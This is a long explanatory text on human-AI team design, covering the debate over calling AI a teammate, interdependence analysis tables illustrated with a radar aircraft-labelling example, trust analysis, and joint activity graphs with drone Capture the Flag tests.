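Some coordination problems appear only when the people change. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends that evaluations report any earlier joint training and the extra coordination that a new pairing needs. At a radar station, every shift change could create a new pairing. Combining people and machines also doesn't reliably improve performance. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites a finding that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, though benefits were more likely when people could rely on the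 AI appropriately.

Supporters of coactive design can reply that neglecting coordination has drawbacks too. Johnson and Vera cite the US Navy's littoral combat ship, which its designers automated so heavily that it was basically meant to sail itself. It needs about 55 sailors, a third of a frigate's crew, but their training takes 18 months instead of six. The ship also achieves only about a third of a frigate's mission goals, so the automation saved no labour for a given amount of mission work. The ship is good evidence that automation can create work for people, but Johnson and Vera have no data on how much effort went into teaming, so it can't show that coactive design would have prevented this.

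### Teammate or tool?

Johnson and colleagues want robots to perform less like remotely operated tools and more like interdependent teammates. Critics object to the words "teammate" and "collaboration". In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Evans, Robbins and Bryson argue that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, and that respect for human dignity may require a sharp distinction between real and false peers. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a related argument by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who prefers "supertools". In this view, talk of teammates makes responsibility unclear and encourages designs that imitate human sociability, while a tool leaves its user clearly in charge.

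Interviews with designers and developers support part of the criticism. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), people who treated language models as teammates found it harder to justify decisions and to say who owned an error. Some delayed or avoided using systems that were technically capable. The same attitude helped with brainstorming and early design work, where the output was provisional and a person would interpret it anyway, but labelling aircraft doesn't fit that description well.

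The idea of a team may also affect the operator's judgement. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) ran an experiment with 56 people and told some of them that they were interdependent with a computer. These participants felt that they were in a team with it, thought its information was better, and conformed to it more. At a radar screen, an operator who conformed more would reject fewer correct labels but make more commission errors. Participants who were encouraged only to share an identity with the computer showed no such effects. Calling the program a tool may therefore do little to protect operators who know that their results depend on it.

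This also makes teamwork harder to measure. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses joint activity theory to develop scales for how cooperative people find an AI partner. A high score might reflect good coordination, or just the kind of affiliation that Nass and colleagues produced with an instruction.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a human-AI team. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 53 papers containing 54 experiments and identifies five main types. The largest, with 18 experiments, is the "AI Assistant", in which a program typically makes a recommendation and a person, who could do the whole task alone, makes the final decision. An operator whose classifier recommends labels fits this description. Hughes and Habli find it difficult to explain how such a program is more than a tool. In another type, a person and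 a program have the same role and share leadership, as when they pass a ball back and forth in a video game.

If a team required an AI that had unique capabilities and that people perceived as a teammate, 25 of the experiments (46%) would no longer qualify. Hughes and Habli also warn against applying findings from one type to another. A result about sharing leadership in a football-like video game may be of little use to an air force whose operators always have the final say. Their review covers only papers with "human-AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords, so it leaves out most older research on automation.

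Cooke and colleagues (2023) defend the word but suggest thinking of machine teammates as members of another species, in a passage that HFES's *Human-AI-Robot Teaming Technical Group* quotes on its page. They deny that the term puts machines in control, and they value it because it lets designers draw on decades of research into human teams. Klein and colleagues were more cautious about the machines themselves, and in 2004 they thought that no automation in use or expected soon could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They thought future agents might at best join a team as a young child or a novice does. Some of that comparison looks dated now that language models can discuss goals in ordinary English, but a model can discuss a shared goal without being committed to it.

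Designers using coactive design do not really need the word "teammate". The AI Assistant is a clear case of soft interdependence, because the person could manage without the program but may do better with it. Whether or not the program is called a teammate, the designer has to work out what the operator can see, anticipate and change. The word is most likely to mislead where it suggests a commitment that nobody has built in. An operator may expect a teammate to give warning before it stops doing its job, but a radar program that has lost a data feed will give that warning only if its designers have specified and tested it.

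## How an interdependence analysis table is built and read

An interdependence analysis table lists the parts of a job in its rows and the members of a team in its columns. Johnson and colleagues based it on hierarchical task analysis, an older technique that divides a job into subtasks and then divides those again. They added columns for who could do each subtask and who could help with it. Filling in these columns gives a designer possible ways to share the work, and each leads to requirements for the software and the display.

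Before building the table, the designer needs to know the task, what each team member can do, and the situation they will work in. The situation can change much of the table, so a radar station might need one table for a quiet shift and another for a busy shift.

### List the work before the workers

The left-hand columns describe the job without saying who or what does it. "Decide which label to apply" is a better row than "The operator confirms the label" because the second gives the work to the operator and assumes that the program has already produced a label.

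Beside each subtask, the designer lists the capacities it requires, including any sensing, perception, decisions or actions. For example, checking an aircraft against flight schedules requires knowing the timetable, knowing the day's changes, and matching a track on the screen to a flight. A program may hold the whole timetable and match tracks quickly, yet have no record that a flight left two hours late.

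Johnson and colleagues leave the level of detail to the designer. One practical test is whether a single colour could describe the whole row. If the program would do half of a subtask well and half badly, the row is too broad and the designer should split it.

### Choose a performer, then swap the roles

The remaining columns come in sets, each for one way of organizing the team. The first column in a set is for the performer, who has the main responsibility for the subtask, and the others are for supporters. The designer fills in one set with the operator as performer and the program as supporter, then another with the roles reversed.

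A column can stand for a particular individual, a category or a role. "The program" could therefore cover several pieces of software, which keeps the table small but may hide that one of them can fail while the others keep working. More columns also mean much more work. Two parties need four cells per row (two alternatives with two columns each), and adding a neighbouring radar crew as a third party raises that to nine.

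Reversing the roles makes the designer consider help in both directions. In a 2001 thesis that influenced coactive design, the roboticist Fong let a person fill gaps in a robot's perception and reasoning. Johnson and colleagues added that the robot could do the same for the person. A designer who considered only how the radar operator could correct the program might overlook whether the program could catch the operator's errors.

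### Two keys for four colours

The designer then colours each cell. The same four colours appear in every column, but they mean different things for performers and supporters:

| Colour | In a performer's column | In a supporter's column |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask | Help may make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but with less than perfect reliability | Help may make the work more reliable |
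| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | The performer needs this help |
| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help, so the performer has to work alone |

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the performer's key with a household robot. The robot is green for getting around an office unaided, yellow for recognizing a coffee mug if it sometimes fails, orange for lifting an object over its 50-pound limit, and red for opening a door if it has no means of doing so. A person who helps the robot recognize mugs is a yellow supporter, and a person who takes some of the weight is an orange supporter. When a person is the performer, a robot that can work out the shortest route much faster is a green supporter.

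Yellow marks a weakness in a performer but a benefit in a supporter. Green is as easy to misread, because a green supporter may be unable to do the subtask alone and may only save the performer some time. A supporter's colour therefore only makes sense together with the performer's. For instance, a green performer can do the subtask without help, so it would be contradictory to mark the supporter orange, which means that help is required.

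The colours also depend on what the team has built so far. In one of Johnson and colleagues' projects, a remote operator controlled a simulated humanoid robot that had to pick up a hose. The operator could see the hose only through the team's software. The published table marks the operator as able to see it because the team had by then built a basic interface with video. Before that, the cell would have needed a different colour.

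### What to look for in the colours

Johnson and colleagues give three guidelines for reading the finished table. The designer looks for team members who lack a capacity that someone else can provide, then for unreliable performers whom someone else could make more reliable. Finally, the designer looks for overlapping capacities, which offer chances to help even when nobody strictly needs it.

The hose task shows how different patterns lead to different decisions. Only the robot could carry out its footsteps. Signals took at least half a second to travel between it and the operator, which was too slow for the operator to help it balance. The team therefore worked hard to make the walking software reliable. The operator could easily recognize the hose, so the team built a way for the operator to mark its position instead of writing software to recognize it.

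Both the robot and the operator could position the hand, but neither was completely reliable, so the team let either of them try and let them help each other. For example, the operator could update the hose's position before the robot moved its hand. This took more work than choosing one performer, but if one approach failed, another could succeed.

Johnson and colleagues say the table does not determine what to do, so a designer still has to choose among the options. A yellow cell shows that someone could help, but the colours do not show whether that help would be worth the time or other resources it takes.

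### From a colour to a requirement

Fong's robot shows how an engineer can turn a coloured cell into something to build. The robot can avoid obstacles, but it isn't fully reliable at judging whether an obstacle is passable. For example, it might stop for tall grass that it could drive through. A person can help with this judgement. With the robot as performer, both its cell and the person's are yellow for this subtask.

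Suppose the designer decides to support this help. Johnson and colleagues derive three requirements from that decision:

- **Observability:** the person cannot judge an obstacle without sensing it, so the robot has to make it visible to them.
- **Directability:** the person's judgement is useless if the robot carries on regardless, so the answer has to change what the robot does.
- **Predictability:** the person has to be able to count on the robot to ask for help before it proceeds.

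Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer. Whenever the robot was uncertain about an obstacle, the screen showed a picture of it with a yes-or-no question, and the answer determined what the robot did next. If the person did not answer in time, the robot decided for itself, so the help was optional, as the yellow cells imply. If the robot's cell had been orange, the robot would have had to wait for an answer.

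More than one design can meet these three requirements. Another designer might, for example, let the person draw a safe route on the picture. The requirements depend on the designer's choice to support the relationship. A designer who preferred to let the robot manage alone would have the same colours in the table but would not need the picture, the question or the warning.

### The aircraft table

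The table below applies the method to the radar screen on a quiet shift. "The program" means both the classifier and the software that turns sensor data into tracks. The ratings are illustrative, and a designer would have to base real ones on tests and operator interviews.

| Subtask and required capacity | Alternative 1: operator performs | Alternative 1: program supports | Alternative 2: program performs | Alternative 2: operator supports |
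|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detect:** notice a radar return among the noise | Yellow: misses faint returns | Yellow: marks likely returns | Yellow: sometimes marks birds or weather | Yellow: rejects obvious mistakes |
| **Fuse sensor data:** combine several feeds into one track in real time | Red: cannot do this by hand | – | Yellow: sometimes merges two aircraft | Red: sees only the finished track |
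| **Classify:** apply a decision tree to the track's data | Yellow: makes slips | Green: puts the likeliest threats at the top | Yellow: uses a cruder tree | Yellow: reviews doubtful cases |
| **State confidence:** estimate the probability *p* that the aircraft is hostile | Yellow: judges from experience | Yellow: supplies figures for similar past tracks | Yellow: relies on past tracks | Yellow: reports changed conditions |
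| **Check flight schedules:** know the timetable and today's changes | Green: can look up flights and make calls | Green: finds likely matches | Yellow: lacks late changes | Yellow: enters late changes |
| **Decide:** compare *p* with the agreed threshold | Yellow: may misjudge under pressure | Yellow: warns of a conflict with the threshold | Green: compares two numbers exactly | Red: cannot improve on this |
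| **Record:** log the label and the reason for it | Green: can write down both | Green: fills in the time and the readings | Orange: does not have the operator's reason | Orange: supplies the reason |

The dash in the second row means that no colour applies to that cell. The operator cannot contribute to fusing the data, so the program has no operator performance to support.

Most of the performers' cells are yellow, as expected in classification work, where no performer is perfect. But yellow covers a wide range. The program's decision tree has about four times the false positive rate of the operator's, yet both performers are yellow. A designer can see from the colours that a second opinion might help, but not how much.

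On a busy shift, the classification row's cells for the operator and the program's support would both turn orange, because the operator could no longer finish without help.

### Three rows, nine requirements

**Classify.** Suppose the designer chooses the second alternative, in which the program labels the aircraft and the operator reviews doubtful cases. The operator can improve on a label only with information that the program's cruder tree ignores, so the display has to show the aircraft's full data as well as the label. The operator also has to know which cases will arrive for review. A fixed rule is enough, such as referring every aircraft with a *p* between 0.3 and 0.5, as long as the program refers it before the label takes effect. The operator also has to be able to replace the label. A designer who asked only for a "correct label" button could easily miss that the program must not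 change the label back when the next radar sweep updates the track.

**Check flight schedules.** The program matches aircraft to flights, and the operator tells it about late changes. To know which changes are missing, the operator has to see which flight the program has matched to each aircraft and when it last updated its timetable. The operator also has to be able to expect a notice when the program finds no match or loses access to the timetable. Otherwise, silence could mean that everything matches or that the check has stopped running. For the operator's help to be effective, the operator needs a way to reject a wrong match and to enter a diversion once for all the flights it affects.

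**Decide.** In the first alternative, the operator chooses the label and the program warns when the choice conflicts with the agreed threshold. With the penalties used earlier, the threshold is 0.4, so the program would warn an operator who called an aircraft with a *p* of 0.6 harmless. The operator has to see *p*, the threshold and the time left to decide. They have to be able to rely on the program to warn them of every conflict and to let no label take effect without their approval. They also need to be able to keep their choice despite the warning, because they may have information that the program lacks. They should be able to overrule the program for only one aircraft at a time, because whoever set the penalties would probably not want an operator to move the threshold for every aircraft mid-shift.

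All nine requirements concern what the operator needs. The designer would derive the program's own needs from the same rows in the same way.

### Trace the workflows

Each row in the table gives the options for one subtask. A workflow is a path from the top row to the bottom, with one performer chosen for each subtask. In six of the seven rows, either performer can do the subtask, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible paths, not counting the choice of whether to use optional help. If regulations reserve the decision for the operator, 32 remain. Tracing a few of these paths shows what the team could do when something goes wrong.

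In a program-led workflow, the program detects the aircraft, fuses the data, labels the aircraft, estimates *p* and checks the schedules. The operator decides and records the result. In an operator-led workflow, the operator spots the return on a raw radar display, the program fuses the data, and the operator does everything else.

Each workflow provides a backup for some failures in the other. If the classifier crashes, the program-led workflow stops at the third row, but the crew can switch to the operator-led one. If the operator is busy on the phone, the operator-led workflow stops, but the program-led one can continue as far as the decision.

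But the operator and the classifier both depend on the program to fuse the sensor data. If it fails, neither has tracks to label. The colours in this row show the problem. The operator is red as a performer, so only the program can do the job. The program is yellow, which means it is unreliable, and its supporter is red, which means nobody can help it. The robot's footsteps in the hose task had the same weakness.

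The software might merge an airliner and a hostile aircraft flying close together into one track, with the identification response of one and the speed of the other. This would be harder to notice than a crash because both workflows would continue with the wrong data. The operator and the program might agree on a label, and the crew could take this as confirmation although both judgements came from the same bad track. The schedule check is more likely to catch the mistake because the timetable comes from outside the sensor system.

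The designer could add the neighbouring radar crew to the table as another performer, since that crew has its own sensors and could read out its tracks over the phone. This would probably be too slow for fifty aircraft, but the operator could check a few important ones this way. The designer could also add a second program that fuses the data by a different method. If neither is possible, the designer should put more effort into making that one step reliable, as the hose team did with walking.

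The hose task is also a reason to keep paths that people rarely use. The operator gave 99% of the arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen and the other 1% by controlling the robot's joints individually. According to Johnson and colleagues, the team would have failed three of its five hose runs without individual joint control. A designer who looked only at how often the operator used each control might have removed it.

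### Colour the table again after a change

New automation can remove a relationship that the team was relying on, so Johnson and colleagues have the designer reassess the whole system each time someone adds a mechanism. They learned why this matters when they tried to automate part of the hose task. They recorded a sequence of actions that had successfully grasped and lifted the hose, then played it back as a script.

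The script often failed because the robot could not verify its own grasp, and the operator had no chance to verify it once the whole sequence ran automatically. The table already showed that the robot lacked this capacity, but the team gave up on the script only after many failures. Evidently, engineers who have the table won't always consult it at the right moment.

The team next had the script run one step at a time and displayed each action before it happened. The operator could now see and anticipate the robot's actions but could not correct them, so any failure meant abandoning the script and recording a new one. Because the robot's hand positioning was still unreliable, observability and predictability were not enough without directability. The final version also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

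Engineers could easily make a similar mistake with the radar screen. Suppose they save time by having the program remove from the display every aircraft that matches a scheduled flight. The operator can no longer notice a wrong match, so the operator's support in the schedule row goes from yellow to red. The program's own cell stays yellow, and the program's mistakes now go uncorrected.

### Can, will and may

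The decision row shows a limit of the colour keys. The program is green because it can easily compare two numbers, and the operator is red as a supporter because there is nothing to improve. Taken literally, these colours mean that the program should make the decision, but they don't show whether anyone has permitted it to. Johnson and colleagues count rules and authority among the reasons for interdependence, but use the colours to rate only capacity.

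Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, address this with an extension they developed at Delft University of Technology. They treat trust in a team member as a belief that the member will perform a particular task successfully in a particular context. Competence is only one part of this. A 2021 version of the table by Johnson and Bradshaw had already included trust in the performer as a single extra item. The Delft extension breaks it down into three questions:

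- **Competence ("Can?"):** does the performer have the skills and knowledge?
- **Willingness ("Will?"):** does the performer intend or prefer to do the task in this role?
- **External factors:** do permissions, resources and other circumstances allow it?

The designer answers these for the human alone, the machine alone, and the two working jointly. Each answer is a tick or a cross, and a single cross rules that option out. For the decision row, with a rule that the program may not decide alone, the answers would be:

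| Who decides | Can? | Will? | External factors | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Program alone | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Both jointly | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The designer uses the last column to work out which of five team configurations are feasible. Either party can work alone, either can work with optional support from the other, or the two can be required to work together. Optional support is possible if the performer could manage alone and joint work is also feasible. The operator in this example can therefore decide alone, with the program's support or jointly with it. The program cannot be the main performer, either alone or with the operator's support.

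The position of the cross also shows what would have to change. A cross under external factors means the obstacle is a rule, so better software will not remove it. A cross under competence calls for training or engineering, and one under willingness may call for a different role.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues use the example of making fries. The machine is not allowed to hold a knife, so only the human can chop the potatoes. The human does not know how to fry and is afraid of getting burnt, so only the machine can do the frying. The human refuses to peel potatoes alone but is willing to do it with the machine, so they can still peel them together. All five configurations are feasible for washing the potatoes. The designer still has to choose among the feasible options, and the table contains no guidance on workload, speed or risk.

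The peeling case shows why willingness should be assessed for each role rather than once for each person. An operator might be happy to label aircraft from a sorted list but object to spending a shift approving labels that a program has already chosen, even though the colour keys would rate the operator as capable of both. Asking whether a simple classifier is willing has no obvious meaning, and a designer could tick willingness in every row. It would matter more for software that can decline a request, as many language models do.

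The ticks in the extension convey less than the colours did. They don't show whether a performer is reliable, or whether help saves time or prevents mistakes. Centeio Jorge and colleagues had used colours in an earlier version that assessed every role separately, but it had 24 cells for each task, and the experts who tried it found it overwhelming. The researchers reduced this to nine in the current version by inferring support from whether joint work was feasible, instead of assessing it directly. In the radar example, this could mislead a designer, because a program might be able to label aircraft jointly with the operator but have no useful way to help an operator who is doing the labelling.

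"Jointly" can also be hard to define. A group of researchers and firefighters who applied the table to a search robot could not easily agree on whether driving it by remote control was joint work or human support. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest splitting such a task further into deciding where to move next, which both the person and the robot can do, and changing the robot's position, which only the robot can do.

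Answers about external factors can change during the work. A kitchen machine might be allowed to use a knife only when nobody is nearby, and an air force might allow a program to label aircraft during an exercise but not on an ordinary day. Centeio Jorge and colleagues propose writing the context into the task, so that "label an aircraft during an exercise" has its own row. The answers then stay fixed, but someone still has to determine which rows apply at any moment. They suggest that software could eventually keep its own copy of the table, update it as the work goes on, and use it to decide when to offer help, though they had not built this software as of 2024.

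## How a joint activity graph represents and runs shared work

A joint activity graph describes shared work in a form that software can run, unlike an interdependence analysis table, which is a guide for designers. Both break a job into parts, but the graph also records how the results of those parts combine and which parts supply information to others.

Johnson, Vignati and Duran set out an early form in *Understanding Human-Autonomy Teaming through Interdependence Analysis* (2018). A parent activity has several child activities, which take place in sequence or in parallel. The parent succeeds when all its children succeed ("and") or when at least one does ("or"). These two choices give four ways of combining the children, and a radar station could use all of them:

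| | All must succeed ("and") | One is enough ("or") |
|---|---|---|
| **In sequence** | Build a track, then label it | Look the flight up in the timetable; if that fails, phone the airport |
| **In parallel** | Log the label and send it to other crews | Two radars search for an aircraft, and either may find it |

The four combinations determine the order of the work and what counts as success. To run the graph, an engineer also has to specify what information passes from one activity to another.

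### The five parts of an activity

Vignati, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Interdependence design principles in practice*, define an activity as a tuple (an ordered list) of five parts, ⟨*J*, *s*, *I*, *O*, *B*⟩:

- *J* is the set of child activities. Each child is a joint activity graph with its own five parts.
- *s* is the synthesis function, which works out the activity's outputs from its own inputs and its children's outputs.
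- *I* is the set of inputs, the information that the activity needs.
- *O* is the set of outputs, the results that it produces.
- *B* is the set of bindings. Each binding links a source to a destination. The source is one of the activity's own inputs or a child's output, and the destination is a child's input or one of the activity's own outputs.

The synthesis function can be any mathematical function, such as "and", "or", a minimum or an average, and the choice of function is part of what the activity means. Vignati and colleagues use the example of going to lunch, which consists of eating and paying. Both have to succeed if the function is "and", but if it is "or", someone who ate and left without paying would have gone to lunch successfully.

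An activity with no children is a leaf. Its synthesis function uses only the activity's own inputs, and running it means calling software or showing a person a request on screen. The same activity can be a leaf for one party and have children for another. For example, a person can usually grab an object without help, so "grab" may need no further detail. A robot's version might include finding the object and choosing an approach, so that a teammate can step in at either point.

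The 2022 definition has no separate entry for sequence. Vignati and colleagues assume that activities can run in parallel unless something prevents it. A binding is one thing that can prevent it, because an activity that uses another's output has to wait for that output.

The tuple also omits the team and its strategy by design. A graph therefore lists the work without assigning it to anyone, so different teams can use the same graph.

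### The radar screen as a graph

Labelling one aircraft might look like this as a joint activity graph:

```
Label one aircraft     in: sensor feeds, timetable   out: label
├─ Fuse sensor data    in: sensor feeds              out: track
├─ Check schedules     in: track, timetable          out: flight match
├─ Classify            in: track, flight match       out: label
│  ├─ First opinion    in: track, flight match       out: hostile or not
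│  └─ Second opinion   in: track, flight match       out: hostile or not
└─ Record              in: label                     out: log entry
```

Inputs and outputs with the same name are bound together, and these bindings determine the order of most of the work. Nothing else can start until there is a track, and "Classify" also has to wait for the result of the schedule check, even if that result is "no match". The two opinions can run at the same time because neither uses the other's output.

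Suppose the program gives the first opinion and the operator gives the second. The tuple has no place for a rule that the two opinions must come from different parties, so the designer would have to add the rule as a restriction on who may take part. Without this restriction, the program could give both opinions.

The designer could also add a binding from the first opinion's output to a new input of the second. The operator would then see the program's label before judging the aircraft. This is how most decision support systems work, and it takes only one extra line in the graph. But the operator would have to wait for the program and could copy its answer.

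### "And", "or" and error rates

The synthesis function of "Classify" largely determines how accurate the pair is. Suppose a newer program has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and a busy operator has rates of 85% and 8%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the operator is no more likely to miss a hostile aircraft when the program misses it, and no more likely to raise a false alarm about a harmless aircraft when the program does.

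Under "and", the pair calls an aircraft hostile only if both parties do, so it catches 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.4% of harmless ones. Under "or", the pair misses a hostile aircraft only if both parties miss it, so it catches 1 − (0.10 × 0.15) = 98.5% of hostile aircraft. It clears a harmless aircraft only if both parties clear it, so it wrongly flags 1 − (0.95 × 0.92) = 12.6% of harmless aircraft, about thirty times as many as under "and".

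Suppose the operator copies the program's label half the time and judges independently the other half. Whenever the operator copies, the pair is only as accurate as the program. Under "and", the true positive rate becomes (0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 76.5%), or about 83.3%, and the false positive rate becomes (0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 0.4%) = 2.7%. The pair catches more hostile aircraft than before but raises nearly seven times as many false alarms, each of which would still appear in the log as two matching opinions.

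The table gives the penalty points for 100 aircraft, 20 of them hostile. The first set of penalties, used so far, gives 12 points for a miss and 8 for a false alarm. The second set swaps the two values.

| Who decides | True positive rate | False positive rate | Points (miss 12, false alarm 8) | Points (miss 8, false alarm 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 90% | 5% | 56 | 64 |
| Operator alone | 85% | 8% | 87 | 101 |
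| Both must say "hostile" | 76.5% | 0.4% | 59 | 41 |
| Either may say "hostile" | 98.5% | 12.6% | 84 | 123 |
| Both, with half copied | 83.3% | 2.7% | 57 | 53 |

Under the first set of penalties, neither "and" nor "or" does better than the program alone. When the program labels an aircraft hostile and the operator labels it non-hostile, it is hostile about 42% of the time. When the program labels it non-hostile and the operator labels it hostile, it is hostile about 22% of the time. The threshold for calling an aircraft hostile is 40%, so the best response to either disagreement is to use the program's label. The operator's opinion never changes the result, so asking for it wastes the operator's time.

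Swapping the penalties raises the threshold to 60%. A "hostile" label from the program is then no longer enough unless the operator agrees, so "and" becomes the best rule. That rule saves about 23 points compared with the program alone, but copying half the labels halves that saving.

A designer therefore needs to know how often each kind of error occurs and how serious it is before choosing a synthesis function. A more elaborate function might do better than "and" or "or". If the operator and the program each gave a probability with their answer, the function could combine the two, and a confident answer from the operator could outweigh an uncertain one from the program.

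Keeping the program's label off the operator's screen would prevent copying but would not guarantee independence, because the operator and the program would still rely on the same track.

### Who needs to know

Bindings also help determine who should receive a new piece of information. Under Vignati and colleagues' rule, information is relevant to an activity under way if it matches one of that activity's inputs. It is also relevant if it matches an input of an earlier activity whose results this one uses, directly or through a chain of other activities. An agent needs any information that is relevant to an activity it is taking part in.

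Their example is a robot that plans a route and then follows it. Planning takes a list of obstacles as input, while following takes only the finished route. News of an obstacle is still relevant to the robot following the route, because the route depended on the old list. In the aircraft graph, a late change to the timetable is relevant to the schedule check and, through its result, to both opinions, but not to fusing the sensor data.

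The software also needs a rule for what counts as a match. Vignati and colleagues describe each item as a set of properties with values. A general description matches a specific item if the item has all the properties in the description, with the same values. "Delayed airliner" would therefore match a report about a particular delayed flight, but a request for news of that flight would not match a report that an unspecified airliner was late.

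The rule saves engineers from writing a separate monitoring routine for each kind of news, but how well it works depends on how completely they have listed the inputs. If an operator hears by phone that a military exercise has started, and no activity has "exercises" as an input, the call counts as irrelevant. A robot programmed to drive to one fixed place, with no inputs, could not respond to any news. Vignati and colleagues found that the more inputs an activity had, the better the team could adapt it.

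The rule leaves another gap because it applies only while the activity is under way. Suppose the crew labels an airliner "hostile" and logs the label, and a minute later the operator learns the flight was diverted. The activity of labelling that aircraft has finished, so the rule doesn't prompt the software to reopen the case. A designer would have to keep the activity open as long as the aircraft was on the screen, or add an activity for reviewing old labels.

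### What the engine does

The engine is the program that runs a graph. A team can have one engine for everyone, one for each agent, or anything in between. Engines communicate with machines through programming interfaces and with people through a screen, where a person can accept a suggested course of action, reject it, or propose another.

During the work, the engine monitors who is participating in each activity. This limits the number of messages, because the engine needs to send a result only to the agents working on that part of the graph. A neighbouring crew busy with other aircraft would not receive every track. Monitoring participation also shows where nobody is working. If the operator is on the phone and no one is giving second opinions, the engine can flag this before a queue builds.

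The engine treats each occurrence of an activity as a separate instance, so thirty aircraft on the screen mean thirty instances of "Label one aircraft". Without separate instances, the engine could not distinguish whether the operator and the program had labeled the same aircraft or different ones.

When several agents take part in the same instance, the team may also need to reconcile their answers. Vignati and colleagues borrow a classification of group tasks from the psychologist Ivan Steiner. People shovelling snow add their efforts together, while people guessing a weight can average their guesses. A group solving a maths problem needs one right answer, and a group climbing a mountain succeeds only if everyone reaches the top. The designer could have drawn "Classify" as a single activity with two participants, instead of giving it two children, without changing the arithmetic.

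Strategy covers choices that depend on the circumstances, such as whether to favour speed or accuracy. The engine takes these preferences from outside the graph and can apply different ones to different activities or agents. On a busy shift, for example, the strategy might be to send the operator the fastest-approaching aircraft first. Strategy should not change "and" to "or", because that rule is part of the graph. A designer who wants a single opinion to be enough on busy shifts should add that option to the graph as an alternative.

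New information often means an agent has to stop what it is doing. Vignati and colleagues found that they had to design for interruption explicitly, planning for both partial results and clean-up. Partial results may still be useful if the engine passes them on with a note that they are less accurate. Clean-up is needed when an interrupted task leaves something reserved. For example, an operator who opens an aircraft's data might reserve it so that nobody else works on it. If a phone call then interrupts the operator, the engine has to release the reservation. Otherwise, the aircraft would have no label but would still appear to have someone working on it.

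### Capture the Flag

Vignati and colleagues learned about clean-up from a failure in their tests. They used a version of Capture the Flag in which two teams of drones try to steal each other's flag. The drones can also carry and place mines, which cannot move by themselves. Mines send enemy drones back to base, and a group of drones can do the same to an enemy it outnumbers. Drones and mines see only a short distance, so sharing what they see is valuable.

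In one case, a drone was carrying a mine when the enemy sent back the teammate that was going for the flag. The first drone correctly switched to going for the flag, but it was still holding the mine, so it kept trying to pick up the flag and failing. Nobody had specified that a drone must put down its load before changing jobs.

The tests were part of DARPA's CREATE, a US defence research programme on teams of machines that work without central communication or control. Every game used the same graph. In simulation, the teams ranged from 5 agents (two drones and three mines) to 23 (20 drones and three mines). Space and safety limited the games with real hardware to five or six agents a side.

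The drones adapted in ways that nobody had programmed as separate behaviours. When no teammate was going for the enemy flag, another drone took over. When two drones headed for the same mine, they detected the conflict and negotiated, and usually one of them chose a different mine. Drones also changed course to avoid enemies that only a distant mine could detect. This worked partly because the software treated a teammate's report like a reading from the drone's own sensors, and recorded how reliable and recent the report was.

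Vignati and colleagues report that these teams did at least as well as centrally controlled ones and coped better with lost agents and broken communications. They give no scores or win rates, so the size of the advantage is unknown. They also do not compare the graph with another way of programming the same drones, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the graph.

All the agents were machines, which is an important difference from a radar station with human operators. A drone can automatically report when it starts or drops an activity, and it processes every message it receives. An operator may start looking at an aircraft without telling anyone and may not notice a message for some time. The engine would have to prompt the operator, which takes time, or estimate what the operator is doing from their clicks.

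Vignati and colleagues, who have worked on this kind of guessing, report some early success in using the graphs to model what human teams were doing in a simulated rescue task, as part of another DARPA programme, ASIST. Huang, Freeman and colleagues describe the setting in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3*. Three people carried out an urban search and rescue mission in the video game Minecraft, while software measured how the team was doing and passed the measurements to automated advisers. Here the graph would help software follow a human team, which is useful but easier than running a team of people and machines.

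### Other ways to represent a task

For decades, planning software has relied on hierarchical task networks, which break large tasks into smaller ones until they reach steps that a machine can carry out. Vignati and colleagues object that these networks neglect what happens when several agents work in parallel, and that people who use them rarely consider how to put the results back together.

Behaviour trees, which come from video games, are also hierarchical and are popular in robotics. The software rechecks the tree many times a second and keeps no memory of earlier checks. A behaviour tree has no bindings either, so its parts usually share information through a common store called a blackboard. This can work well for one robot, but an engineer can't tell from the tree which activities depend on which information. A joint activity graph responds to events, such as a new track, instead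 of being rechecked constantly, which makes it easier to work out afterwards why an agent changed course.

The joint activity graph most closely resembles TAEMS, which Decker developed in a 1995 thesis on coordinating groups of software agents. TAEMS already had functions for combining the quality of subtasks, such as minimum, maximum and average, and hard and soft relationships between tasks, much like the hard and soft interdependence of coactive design. *TAEMS (continued)*, a University of Massachusetts slide, explains that these relationships can also be harmful, with one task ruling out another or making it go worse.

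Vignati and colleagues say they draw heavily on TAEMS and think their graphs cover most or all of its concepts. That seems overstated for soft relationships. TAEMS records how much one task changes the quality or duration of another. The 2022 tuple has bindings, which express that one activity needs another's output, but no entry for optional help, such as sorting the aircraft by likely threat. A binding would make the operator wait for the sorted list, and leaving it out would hide the relationship. A designer could presumably handle this in the strategy, but soft interdependence is so central to coactive design that one might expect to find it in the graph.

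The tuple also omits harmful relationships. *A Formal Graphical Language of Interdependence in Teamwork* (Wei, Hindriks and colleagues, 2019) includes them in a rival notation. One activity can affect whether another achieves its goal (by enabling or disabling it) or how efficiently it does so (by enhancing or inhibiting it). Each effect can be definite or possible. In one diagram, two robots set out to fetch the only green box, and each can definitely disable the other's plan. The designer learns from this not to give both robots the same goal. At the radar screen, a long explanation that slows the operator down would count as a possible inhibition.

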